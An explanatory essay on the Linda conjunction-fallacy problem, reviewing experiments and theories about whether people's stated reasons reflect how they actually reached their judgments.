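# Whether stated reasons show how a conclusion was reached: the conjunction fallacy and post-hoc justification

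## What it means for a reason to match the process behind a conclusion

The reason a person gives for a belief may describe the mental steps that led to it, or it may be a sensible defence that the person found afterwards. Psychologists and philosophers want to know how often stated reasons match those steps, and how anyone could tell. One of the best-known problems in this research concerns an imaginary woman named Linda.

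*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. In the shortest version of the problem, people read this sketch and choose whether "Linda is a bank teller" or "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" is more probable. In a longer version, reproduced in *Introduction to Cognitive Science* (Rapaport, 2007), people rank these two statements and six others from most to least probable. The others are that Linda is active in the feminist movement, teaches elementary school, works in a bookstore and takes yoga classes, is a psychiatric social worker, belongs to the League of Women Voters, or sells insurance.

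Suppose a respondent, Anna, picks the feminist bank teller, as most of Tversky and Kahneman's respondents did. When someone asks her why, she says Linda sounds much more like a feminist than a bank teller.

This exchange involves three things that are easily confused. The process is the mental steps that produced Anna's answer. A justification is a consideration that someone offers to show that her answer is right, whether or not it helped produce the answer. Anna's stated reason is what she says when someone asks her why.

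### What would justify the answer

Nothing could justify Anna's answer, and a short derivation shows why. Write T for Linda's being a bank teller and F for her being a feminist. If Linda is a bank teller, then either she is a feminist as well or she is not. These two possibilities do not overlap, so their probabilities add up:

P(T) = P(T and F) + P(T and not F)

A probability cannot be negative, so the last term is zero or more. It follows that

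P(T and F) ≤ P(T)

Under the conjunction rule, "A and B" is never more probable than A alone. Suppose 100 women fit Linda's description, five of them are bank tellers, and four of those five are feminists. A woman picked at random from the 100 has a 5 percent chance of being a bank teller and a 4 percent chance of being a feminist bank teller. The two chances would be equal if all five tellers were feminists, but the second can never be higher than the first.

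In this example, 80 percent of the tellers are feminists. That figure is the probability that Linda is a feminist given that she is a bank teller, which is not the probability Anna was asked for.

Tversky and Kahneman point out that the conjunction rule holds whether or not the two attributes are independent, and that it also holds in several nonstandard theories of probability and belief. People can disagree about how likely Linda is to work in a bank without breaking the rule. They break it only if they judge "A and B" more probable than A, and someone who does this when comparing the two statements directly commits the conjunction fallacy.

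### What might have produced it

The derivation shows that Anna made an error, but not how she came to make it. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people answer the Linda question with a heuristic, a shortcut that uses an easier assessment to answer a hard question. Here the easier assessment is representativeness, meaning how well a case matches the typical member of a category. Linda is a poor match for the typical bank teller and a better match for a feminist one. What is more representative is usually also more frequent, but not always. Tversky and Kahneman asked 105 people about Hollywood actresses, and 65 percent thought it more representative of an actress to have divorced more than four times than to vote Democratic. In a different group of 102, 83 percent thought that more actresses vote Democratic than have divorced that often. Adding a fitting detail can therefore make a description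 more representative, even though it can never make the description more probable.

Tversky and Kahneman define a judgmental heuristic as a strategy of this sort "whether deliberate or not". Using a heuristic therefore does not by definition mean being unaware of it, which matters for the common claim that the Linda problem shows that people are unaware of their own heuristics. Anna might have gone by resemblance knowingly, because she thought it was a decent guide, or she might have found the answer obvious without noticing that she had compared anything. Tversky and Kahneman did stress processes that they thought were often neither deliberate nor conscious.

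Many psychologists describe the Linda answer in terms of two kinds of thinking. Evans (2008), in *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition*, reviewed many such theories and found that nearly all separate fast, automatic, unconscious processes from slow, deliberate, conscious ones, usually called System 1 and System 2. In these terms, Anna's answer comes from a quick impression, and slower thinking, which could have checked it against the conjunction rule, does not correct it. Evans warned against concluding that the mind contains exactly two systems, because there are several kinds of fast process and the theories disagree about whether fast and slow thinking compete in parallel or fast thinking shapes what slow thinking works on. He also noted that many researchers think people often use conscious reasoning to invent explanations for behaviour that unconscious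 processes control. That hypothesis needs its own evidence, because a person can reach an answer quickly and still be right about how she reached it.

### When a stated reason tracks the process

A stated reason matches the process behind a conclusion if the reason would have been different had the process been different. *Reasons for Action*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help to reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to have it, but some members of the government own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks.

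A minister might vote for a tax purely to raise the value of her shares, but tell reporters that it will reduce child obesity. Her stated reason is a good justification for the vote but a false explanation of it. If she had owned no shares and had voted for the tax after reading the health evidence, she would have told reporters the same thing. Her stated reason therefore does not track the process that led to her vote. A colleague who admits that he voted for the tax to raise the value of his own shares gives a true explanation, but it does not justify his vote.

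In the imagined version, the minister's statement about obesity truly explains her vote. But the reporters learn nothing about her motives from it, because she would have said it whether or not it was true. So a stated reason can be true without tracking the speaker's motives.

Anna's position is similar to the frank colleague's. Resemblance cannot justify ranking the feminist bank teller above the bank teller, but if she did go by resemblance, she has described her process correctly. Whether her reason tracks the process depends on what she would have said if she had reached the same answer another way, such as by guessing or misreading the question. One reply from one person cannot settle that, so researchers have to change the process and see whether the reasons change with it.

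Philosophers discuss a related question about the basing relation, the relation between a belief and a reason for which someone holds it. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes an account on which people hold a belief for a reason if they are disposed to revise or give up the belief when they lose the reason. This suggests testing a stated reason by removing it and seeing whether the person still holds the conclusion. But the test can fail when a person has two reasons, each sufficient alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* compares this to a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle. The table would still stand without the corner legs, even though they were holding it up. Likewise, a person can keep a conclusion after losing a reason that helped produce it. The philosopher Kevin McCain deals with this by setting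 redundant causes aside before asking whether a change in the reason would change the belief.

The same entry describes a stranger case, which the philosopher Keith Lehrer devised in 1971. A lawyer defends a man whom everyone believes guilty of eight murders. The evidence shows that the man committed seven. The lawyer has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards, and he believes his client is innocent of the eighth murder because the cards indicate it. He then finds a complicated argument that proves the man's innocence of that murder. He sees that the argument works, but the crimes are so horrible, and he wants so badly to have the killer of all eight victims caught, that the argument alone could never have convinced him. Only the cards sustain his belief. Lehrer held that the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman, another philosopher, was unconvinced, because the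 lawyer had based his belief solely on the cards.

They disagree about whether the lawyer's belief is justified, but they can agree completely on what caused it. If the lawyer presents his argument in court, the jury has good reason to accept it but would be wrong to assume it shows how he made up his mind.

### Lying, confabulation and rationalization

The minister with the shares is probably lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) treats as traditional the definition that to lie is to tell someone what one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. By this definition, someone who sincerely says something false is not lying, and a lie can happen to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by sending them to look for his comrade in a cemetery, and the comrade turns out to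 be there.

A person who confabulates gives a false account of why she judged or acted as she did, and believes it. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) distinguishes confabulation from related phenomena using three imaginary participants in a psychology experiment. Each chooses the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and, when the experimenter asks why, says it was the brightest.

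- Sylvia really did think that the pair on the right was the brightest, and chose it for that reason. She is wrong about the stockings and right about herself.
- Roberto chose the pair because of its position, without realising it. He confabulates, and he comes away with a false belief about the stockings as well.
- Swati also chose by position, but she hears the question as a request for a justification. She looks for something good to say about the pair and makes no attempt to describe what moved her.

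The three participants give identical answers, so a listener cannot tell them apart from the words alone. Swati's case also shows that the question "why?" is ambiguous, because people can use it to ask for either the cause of a conclusion or a defence of it. An experimenter who wants the cause may get a defence from someone who has misunderstood nothing.

Confabulation can do harm when the invented reasons are respectable, because they make a bias behind the decision harder to find. In the essay *Confabulation*, a member of a hiring panel recommends Tim over Arya and sincerely says that Tim is more confident and experienced. The candidates are equal in both respects, and the preference comes from the panel member's unnoticed reaction to Arya's ethnicity and appearance.

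Rationalization is finding a justification for a conclusion that one has already reached in some other way. *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) gives the example of Dana, who receives a $20 bill in change from a newspaper seller who meant to give her $1. She wants to keep it. She tells herself that a man who cannot count change should not be selling papers, that some of his papers were wet last week, and that everyone else would keep the money. If she had seen another customer do this, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

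Schwitzgebel and Ellis give the word a narrower meaning than the definition above. For them, the search for reasons must be sincere, it must come after the person already favours the conclusion, and it must be biased by something with no real bearing on the truth, such as Dana's wish for the money. They accept that looking for reasons afterwards can be good reasoning, as when a reader expects an ice cream manufacturers' study on the health benefits of ice cream to be flawed and looks for the flaw. A related term, myside bias, means the tendency to look for reasons that favour the view one already holds.

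Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest two checks. Would Dana have stayed about as confident if her justifications had not been available, either by finding others or by giving up the attempt to justify herself? And would she have found those justifications too weak if she had not wanted to keep the money? Answers of yes to both point to rationalization, though they treat these answers as symptoms and not as a definition. Even a strongly motivated thinker sometimes gives up a conclusion when she can't find a plausible argument for it, and a habitual rationalizer sometimes finds an argument that would convince her without the motive.

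In rational action, a person uses their beliefs and desires to work out what to do. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) defines rationalization as acting first and then making up the beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational. The person often adopts them, which Cushman thinks is beneficial on average. For example, an infant who instinctively pulls back from a high edge may conclude afterwards that heights are dangerous. That belief did not cause the movement, but it is true and useful. Cushman says little about how people rationalize beliefs, so his account fits the Linda problem less closely, but it is a reason not to assume that a false explanation has no other value.

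A person can rationalize without confabulating. If Dana tells a friend that the wet papers make it fair to keep the $20, she is defending her conduct. If she sincerely says that the wet papers are why she kept it, she is also giving a false account of the cause.

### Accuracy without introspection

Even if Anna's account of her own process is correct, she may not have observed that process. Introspection is first-person access to one's own mental states or processes, but people can learn about themselves in other ways. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) explains, a person might discover that she is angry by seeing her face in a mirror, or infer that she likes Thai food from the fact that she keeps driving across town to get it. Anyone who knew her could reach the same conclusions from the same evidence. Philosophers also generally restrict introspection to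 what is happening in the mind now or was happening a moment ago, so an explanation given minutes after a choice relies at least partly on memory.

Anna might have read about the Linda problem years ago and forgotten the details. When asked why she chose her answer, she reasons that people usually answer such questions by resemblance and that she probably did too. She would be right, and she would have reached that conclusion much as a psychologist would. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that when people correctly report how they made a judgment or choice, it is generally because they applied a theory about what causes what and the theory happened to be true.

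Some researchers add an observer comparison, which tests whether people explain their own choices better than outsiders who see the same choices. If the outsiders do just as well, the choosers may have been right about themselves without using anything that only they could know. If the choosers do better, their advantage could come from introspection or from memories of their own past choices that the outsiders lack.

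## How people arrive at the Linda answer

Anna picked the feminist bank teller and said that Linda sounded more like a feminist. Researchers can check that reason only against the process that produced her answer, and psychologists disagree about what that process is. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018), in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, noted that no explanation had been generally accepted.

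Anna may have judged by resemblance, as Tversky and Kahneman proposed. Or she may have taken "probable" to mean something like "plausible", judged how strongly the sketch supported each statement, or made two rough estimates that happened to come out in the wrong order. Whether her stated reason is true depends on which of these she did.

### The original experiments

Tversky and Kahneman first asked 88 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia to rank the eight statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each group. Eighty-five percent ranked the active feminist above the feminist bank teller, and the feminist bank teller above the bank teller.

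Three other groups, with different amounts of statistical training, ranked the same eight statements by probability. Among undergraduates with no background in statistics, 89 percent ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. So did 90 percent of graduate and medical students who had taken at least one statistics course, and 85 percent of doctoral students in decision science at Stanford's business school, who had taken several advanced courses.

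Tversky and Kahneman expected people to notice the problem when both statements appeared in one list. But untrained undergraduates who saw both gave the feminist bank teller an average rank of 3.3 and the bank teller 4.4. Undergraduates whose lists contained only one of the two statements gave them the same average ranks.

The average ranks for probability and for resemblance correlated at .98. This fits the idea that people answered the probability question by judging resemblance, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The sketch does make it more likely that Linda is a feminist, so someone who estimated the single statements sensibly would also rank "feminist" near the top and "bank teller" near the bottom. The two rankings could therefore agree closely on most of the list, whatever led people to rank "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller".

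In a control experiment, Tversky and Kahneman left out the sketch and described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman. Almost everyone then ranked the feminist bank teller as less likely than both the bank teller and the feminist. So something about the sketch leads people to the error, not just the "and" in the statement. Any account of how people reach the Linda answer has to explain why the sketch has this effect.

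They then tried to make the relation between the two statements so plain that people could not miss it:

| Version of the Linda question | People | Share favouring the feminist bank teller |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate the probability of each from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| The same ratings, with "whether or not" added | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
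| Choose one statement to bet on, to win $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate the probability of each from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with statistics courses | 36% |

A person who sees "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" might take the shorter statement to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. That reading makes less sense in the rating version, where people rated each statement separately, yet the error was almost as common. The "whether or not" version ruled out that reading by describing Linda as a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". More than half still rated the feminist bank teller higher.

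Many of them may have taken those extra words as a hint that Linda leaned towards feminism. When separate groups rated the statements, "bank teller" averaged 3.3, the "whether or not" version 3.9 and the feminist bank teller 4.5. The first two descriptions cover the same women, so mentioning feminism seems to have raised the rating.

Statistical training helped the graduate students in the rating task but did little for the doctoral students who ranked eight statements. Apparently people can know the conjunction rule and still not notice that it applies. Expertise in the subject did not prevent the error either. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 physicians short case histories, including one of a woman with blood clots in the lung. On average, 91 percent judged a rare symptom together with a typical one to be more probable than the rare symptom alone. That answer would not have been an error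 if the physicians had taken each symptom to be the patient's only one, but when the researchers asked 62 of them whether they had, 60 said no.

In another experiment, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Of 147 students, 65 percent gave a higher figure for the second question. The rate fell to 25 percent when the questions asked how many of 100 surveyed men fitted each description, and to 11 percent among students who also estimated first how many of the 100 were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman thought that counts led people to picture a group of men, which let them see that the men over 55 who had had heart attacks were only some of the men who had had heart attacks.

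Tversky and Kahneman attributed the errors in the health survey to the link between age and heart attacks. The survey includes no personality sketch, so resemblance to a type of person cannot explain them. In a version about a single man, Mr. F., 58 percent of respondents judged it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the question instead paired Mr. F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated man, Mr. G., 29 percent made the corresponding error. Their account is therefore broader than representativeness. They propose that a question prompts some easy assessment, such as resemblance or the strength of a causal link, and that this assessment shapes the judgment of probability.

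Tversky and Kahneman thought that judging how closely Linda resembles a description could affect people's estimates of its probability in three ways. People may deliberately use resemblance to estimate probability. Resemblance may influence their estimate without their intending it. Or they may fail to see that resemblance and probability are different things. The error rates would be the same in each case, so they can't be used to tell whether people are aware of the heuristic they use.

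### Whether people answer a different question

Anna made no mistake about probability if she reasonably understood the question to be about something else. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argued that many people understand it that way. They drew on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that listeners assume a speaker's remarks are relevant. The sketch of Linda is irrelevant to the conjunction rule, which holds whatever she is like. Readers who assume the experimenter included the sketch for a reason will therefore look for a meaning of "probable" that makes it useful. Dictionaries offer several, including "plausible" and "credible". If Anna took the question this way, her remark about resemblance is true and justifies her answer to the question as she understood it.

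To find out how people understood the word "probability" in the Linda problem, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom committed the conjunction fallacy. The students then had to explain the word to an imaginary participant whose German was poor. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who committed the fallacy gave no mathematical paraphrase.

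There are two reasons for caution about this result. The students paraphrased the word after they had ranked the statements, so some may have been looking for a meaning that made sense of their answer. And the most common paraphrase, "possibility", would not make the answer right, because if Linda could be a feminist bank teller, she could also be a bank teller.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer's other experiments changed the task and checked whether the answers changed, which is a better way to study the process. In one, students rated how typical Linda was of each group before ranking the probabilities. The researchers reasoned that the typicality question would give the sketch a purpose, and that students would not expect to be asked the same thing twice, so they would be more likely to interpret "probable" mathematically. The error rate was 59 percent, compared with 88 percent among students who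 only ranked the probabilities. Among students who thought aloud, it was 27 percent with the typicality question and 82 percent without it.

The result fits their account, but it also fits Tversky and Kahneman's suggestion that some people fail to separate resemblance from probability. Answering a question about each could make the difference obvious to someone who had already understood "probable" correctly. The students' comments also show that people can rank the options correctly without using the conjunction rule. Of the 16 who thought aloud after rating typicality and ranked the feminist bank teller last, five mentioned that feminist bank tellers are a subset of bank tellers, and seven thought that nobody could be both a feminist and a bank teller.

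Hertwig and Gigerenzer then asked students how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, how many were feminists and how many were both. None of 20 students made the error in one experiment and 3 of 23 did in another. The rate stayed low, at 16 percent, when the question described only Linda and did not give the size of the group. But when students read about 200 women, one of whom was Linda, and estimated the "probability" of each statement, 67 percent made the error. Hertwig and Gigerenzer concluded that the wording mattered more than having a group of a definite size to picture.

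This is good evidence against the simplest version of Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, in which the improvement comes from stating the number of people. It is less decisive about whether people misunderstand "probable". Asking "how many" rules out readings such as "plausible", but it also prompts people to count members of a group, which could change how they think even if they had understood "probable" correctly.

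The error rate also depends on how people are asked to answer. Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues (2021), in *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, report that Hertwig and the psychologist Valerie Chase reduced it from 78 to 42 percent by asking people to estimate probabilities instead of ranking them. Hertwig and Chase thought that people combine the two probabilities by some rule when they estimate but not when they rank. If so, people may reach the Linda answer by more than one process, and a reason that is accurate for someone who ranked the statements could be wrong for someone who estimated their probabilities.

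Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated the objection about meaning and devised a betting game that used neither "probable" nor "and". A die with four green faces and two red ones was rolled 20 times, and players won $25 if the sequence they chose appeared. The options included RGRRR and GRGRRR, which is the same sequence with a green added at the front. The shorter sequence must appear whenever the longer one does, yet 65 percent of those playing for real money chose the longer one, which has a share of greens more typical of the die.

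Hertwig and Gigerenzer answered that players might have thought they were betting on the number of greens and reds in any order. In that case the longer sequence is the better bet, because two greens in six rolls has a chance of about 8 percent and one green in five has about 4 percent. In a follow-up, Tversky and Kahneman put the extra green at the end, so that the two options began identically, and 63 percent still preferred the longer one. This does not settle the question, because the longer option still had two greens in six rolls and the same misunderstanding would make it attractive. Betting on Linda herself rules out this confusion, and the error rate in that version fell from 85 to 56 percent. The fall suggests that the word "probable" misleads some people, although a majority still chose a bet that could never do better than the alternative.

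Maguire and colleagues defend the usual answer in another way, arguing that outside games of chance, people judge an event by how much it would surprise and teach them. Four heads followed by two tails is less probable than four heads in a row, but it looks more ordinary, because four heads in a row might suggest a biased coin. When Maguire and colleagues reworded the standard problems so that people had less to learn from the outcome, the effect shrank. Tversky and Kahneman had considered an explanation based on surprise and rejected it as incomplete, because people also make the error when they estimate how common something is.

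### What people take "and" to mean

Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party means everyone who is either, not only the colleagues who are also friends. If people read "bank tellers and feminists" the same way, they would be right to give it the higher number.

In an unpublished study from 1997, Hertwig asked students in Munich how many of 1,000 women like Linda fitted one of three descriptions. The average estimate was 132 for "bank tellers" and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Nearly a third of those who judged the "and" phrase asked the experimenter which meaning was intended.

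Kahneman doubted that this explained his own results, and he and Hertwig agreed to test the question together. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes three experiments, with Barbara Mellers as the arbiter. Each participant estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted a single description. The key description was "bank tellers and are feminists", which is awkward but can hardly mean "or". Hertwig expected this wording to remove the effect, while Kahneman expected the effect to remain.

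Twenty years later Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test online with 1,032 people. The experiments differed in whether people also judged filler items, which were descriptions such as "high school teachers" that had no part in the comparison. The average estimates out of 100 were:

| Description | First experiment (one filler) | Second experiment (no filler) | Third experiment (five fillers) | 2021 replication (no filler) |
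|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |

These figures compare answers from different people, so they do not show that any one person committed the conjunction fallacy. They do show whether a narrower description seems to cover more women than a broader one.

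The clearer phrase made no difference in the first and third experiments, as Kahneman had predicted, but it removed the effect in the second, as Hertwig had predicted. Afterwards Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the effect, and stressed that the choice of filler items could make the effect appear or disappear. Kahneman admitted that the second experiment had completely surprised him. He suggested that people who judge a single description pay closer attention to its wording, while a filler item leads them to compare descriptions by their general fit.

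The replication counts against both men's explanations of the second experiment. It also had no filler items, so if either explanation were right, the clearer phrase should have removed the effect. The two phrases gave almost the same result, with estimates roughly double the estimate for bank tellers alone. The replication deserves more weight because its groups had about 250 people each, compared with about 100 in the second experiment.

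The original control without the sketch also counts against the "or" reading. There are more people who are bank tellers or feminists than there are bank tellers, with or without the sketch of Linda, so people who understood "and" as "or" should have ranked the combination higher in the control too, and almost none did. Tversky and Kahneman had also tested how people read "and" with a question about the tennis player Björn Borg. In that study, 72 percent thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. When they asked 56 other students which imaginary matches fitted each description, nearly all understood the descriptions in the standard way.

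The effect does not appear with every sketch. Mellers and colleagues also asked about James, a rebellious young man from a bohemian family, who seemed likely to be an artist and unlikely to be a Republican. In their replication, Chandrashekar and colleagues found no effect for him. People estimated that 18.4 in 100 men like James were Republicans and 15.2 were "Republicans and artists", possibly because his sketch separates the two categories less sharply than Linda's does. The estimates for feminists and bank tellers differed by almost 49 points, while those for artists and Republicans differed by about 18.

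### How much the sketch supports each statement

Philosophers say that evidence confirms a hypothesis when it raises the hypothesis's probability, so evidence can strongly support a statement that remains improbable. Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2007) proposed in *Probability, Confirmation, and the Conjunction Fallacy* that people who give the usual Linda answer are often making a sound judgment of this kind of support.

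Suppose that before reading the sketch, Anna would give a woman of Linda's age a .05 chance of being a bank teller and a .01 chance of being a feminist bank teller. The sketch makes banking seem less likely, so the probability of "bank teller" falls to .03. It also makes feminism much more likely, and the probability of "feminist bank teller" rises to .027:

| Statement | Before the sketch | After the sketch | Change |
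|---|---|---|---|
| Bank teller | .05 | .03 | −.02 |
| Feminist bank teller | .01 | .027 | +.017 |

The feminist bank teller is still slightly less probable than the bank teller, as the conjunction rule requires. But the sketch has raised the probability of the first and lowered that of the second, because one in five of the imagined bank tellers was a feminist before the sketch and nine in ten are after it. If Anna is asked which statement is more probable but reports which one the sketch supports, she will choose the feminist bank teller. Her stated reason would then be close to the truth, since the statement gets its support from Linda's likeness to a feminist.

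How strongly evidence confirms a claim can differ from how probable the claim is. Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013), in *On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy*, used this difference to compare their account with its rivals. Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation*, describe one of the scenarios, about a person with a degree in violin performance. People judged whether this person was more likely to be an expert mountaineer, or an expert mountaineer with a second attribute. The second attribute was either giving music lessons, which the degree supports, or owning an umbrella, which is common but unrelated to the degree. More people committed the fallacy when the second attribute was giving music lessons.

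The umbrella matters because, on several other accounts, the error depends on how probable the added attribute is. On one of these, people average the probabilities of the two parts, so adding something as likely as owning an umbrella should produce many errors. Across four studies, Tentori and colleagues found that errors depended on whether the evidence supported the added attribute, not on how probable it was.

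This is evidence against averaging, but it does not distinguish confirmation from representativeness. Giving music lessons also fits the typical violinist, while owning an umbrella fits violinists no better than other people, so judging by resemblance would produce the same pattern.

Fisk and colleagues tested the account more directly by asking 80 people to judge both the probabilities and the support. In their version of the Linda problem, where people gave numbers from 0 to 100, 36 percent committed the fallacy. In an analysis combining Linda with the violinist and with Bill, a dull accountant who might play jazz, people who thought the evidence supported the added attribute more strongly also judged it more probable, but they were not significantly more likely to commit the fallacy.

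Some of the results fit the account. The fallacy was more common among people who thought the evidence counted more heavily against the unlikely attribute, such as being a bank teller. In two problems without a sketch, where one attribute supported the other, stronger support was associated with more errors once the analysis allowed for differences between people. Fisk and colleagues also found signs that support for the added attribute may affect some people and not others. Their study weakens the case for confirmation but doesn't overturn the earlier experiments, because it measured differences in judgments that people already held, while Tentori and colleagues changed the attributes themselves.

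### Errors in estimating

Anna may have tried to estimate the probabilities properly and been let down by her memory. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, suppose that people estimate how probable something is by counting examples in memory, and that they misread each memory with a small probability d. Let P be the estimate a person would give without any misreading. A share P of the memories are real examples, and the person reads a fraction 1 − d of these correctly. The remaining share, 1 − P, are not examples, but the person mistakenly counts a fraction d of them. The average estimate is therefore

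(1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d

Miscounting memories pulls every estimate towards one half. Rare things seem more common than they are because a person has many more memories to wrongly count than to wrongly leave out.

If the true values are .05 for "bank teller" and .045 for "feminist bank teller", and d is .10 for both, the average estimates are .14 and .136, which are in the right order but very close. Each person's own estimates vary around these averages, so many people will rate "feminist bank teller" as more probable by chance. But if the two estimates vary independently and by the same amount, this should happen no more than about half the time, and in the ranking task it happened nearly nine times in ten.

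Higher rates are possible if people make more mistakes when they check a memory for two attributes at once. Costello and Watts assume the same error rate for every kind of event, but suppose it is .10 for "bank teller" and .15 for "feminist bank teller":

- Bank teller: (1 − .20) × .05 + .10 = .14
- Feminist bank teller: (1 − .30) × .045 + .15 = .18

Now the feminist bank teller has the higher estimate on average, although nobody has used resemblance or misunderstood the question.

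These error rates predict the wrong order when there is no sketch. If an ordinary 31-year-old woman has a .05 chance of being a bank teller and a .01 chance of being a feminist one, the average estimates are .14 and .157, so people should still favour the feminist bank teller. In the control experiment almost nobody did. An error rate of .11 for the combination gives the right order in both cases, because the average estimate for the feminist bank teller is then .145 with the sketch and .118 without it, compared with .14 for the bank teller. Noise can therefore explain why the sketch matters, but in this example only if the error rate for the combination is between about .104 and .133.

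The best evidence for noise comes from a different calculation. For any two events, probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

If every estimate has the same error rate, the formula adds d to each of the four terms. Two terms are added and two are subtracted, so the errors cancel. In two experiments, Costello and Watts found that people's estimates, combined in this way, came very close to zero on average, even though the separate estimates were biased. They argued that people who relied on heuristics would have no reason to produce biases that balance so closely. The errors no longer cancel exactly if statements with "and" or "or" have a higher error rate, the change that makes high rates of the fallacy easier to explain.

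In *The Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) reach similar estimates without assuming that people misread their memories. They propose that people think of a few examples and then adjust their estimate, because small samples are often misleading. Someone who thinks of eight women, none of them bank tellers, should not conclude that the probability is zero.

One simple adjustment adds one imaginary example that fits and one that does not. With eight examples and a true probability of .05, the average estimate is (8 × .05 + 1) ÷ 10, which is .14 again. If the person thinks of only five examples for the feminist bank teller, whose true probability is .045, the average estimate is (5 × .045 + 1) ÷ 7, or .175. The estimate for the feminist bank teller is higher because the adjustment is larger when the sample is smaller.

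Zhu and colleagues showed that their sampling model and the noise model make the same average predictions for single events and for combinations with "and" or "or". Average Linda estimates therefore can't distinguish between the two models. The models make different predictions for conditional probabilities, such as the chance that Linda is a feminist given that she is a bank teller, and in two new experiments the sampling model matched people's average judgments better.

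The umbrella result is hard to explain by random error. Expert mountaineers who own umbrellas are nearly as common as expert mountaineers, so the two probabilities are very close and random errors should often reverse their order. Far fewer mountaineers give music lessons, yet people made more mistakes with that combination. If random error explained Anna's answer, resemblance would be at most part of the cause. The sketch would have made the two probabilities nearly equal, but an error in recall would have put them in the wrong order without her knowing. Her remark that Linda sounds like a feminist would then be a sincere but mistaken account of why she ranked one above the other.

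Some models of judgment borrow the mathematics of quantum physics. In these models, considering one question can change a person's answer to the next, so thinking about whether Linda is a feminist could make her seem more likely to be a bank teller. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) analyzes such models and shows that a simple quantum model can reproduce the Linda results, but that a trivial model with nothing quantum in it can too. The two probabilities people give therefore put very few limits on the process that could have produced them.

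## What people say about their Linda answer

When Anna says she chose the feminist bank teller because Linda sounded like a feminist, she describes the process Tversky and Kahneman proposed. Yet people often cite the Linda problem as evidence that we are unaware of our heuristics.

The argument for that claim is roughly that people answer the Linda question by resemblance, that resemblance cannot justify the answer, and that people give the answer up once someone explains why. The conclusion is that they did not know they were going by resemblance.

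Psychologists still dispute whether people answer by resemblance. Even if everyone did, the conclusion would not follow, because Anna might know exactly how she reached her answer without knowing that the method was unsound. To show that people are unaware of the heuristic they used, researchers need evidence about the reasons people give.

### Choosing between two arguments

Tversky and Kahneman gave 58 undergraduates the sketch of Linda, the two statements and an argument for each. One argument was that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller, because all feminist bank tellers are bank tellers, but some bank tellers are not feminists and Linda could be one of them. The other was that the feminist bank teller is the likelier description, because Linda seems more like an active feminist than like someone who works in a bank. Of the students, 65 percent chose the argument about resemblance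 as the more convincing.

Most of these students could recognise resemblance as a reason for the answer when they saw it in writing. But they were judging arguments rather than explaining their own choices, and an argument can convince someone even if it played no part in her thinking. The result also makes Anna's remark less informative. If most people think resemblance is a good reason, they may give it however they reached the answer, just as the minister would mention child obesity whatever her motive.

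At the same university, 85 percent of another group had picked the feminist bank teller when shown the two statements without arguments. The lower figure of 65 percent suggests that the valid argument persuaded some people who would otherwise have made the error. Most were not persuaded, so the error does not come only from failing to think of the conjunction rule.

Tversky and Kahneman ran a similar test using their game of betting on sequences of die rolls. They asked 88 Stanford students which of two arguments, if any, was correct. The valid argument was that a player can win on the shorter sequence and lose on the longer one, but never the other way round. The other was that the longer sequence's mix of colours is closer to what the die should produce. This time 76 percent chose the valid argument, although more than 60 percent of other students had preferred to bet on the longer sequence.

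Tversky and Kahneman thought the gamble helped because it drew attention to the conditions under which each bet pays. That is plausible, but the tests also differed in other ways. The Linda students were asked which argument was more convincing, while the dice students were asked which was correct. The two groups also attended different universities, and the valid dice argument spelled out who would win and lose.

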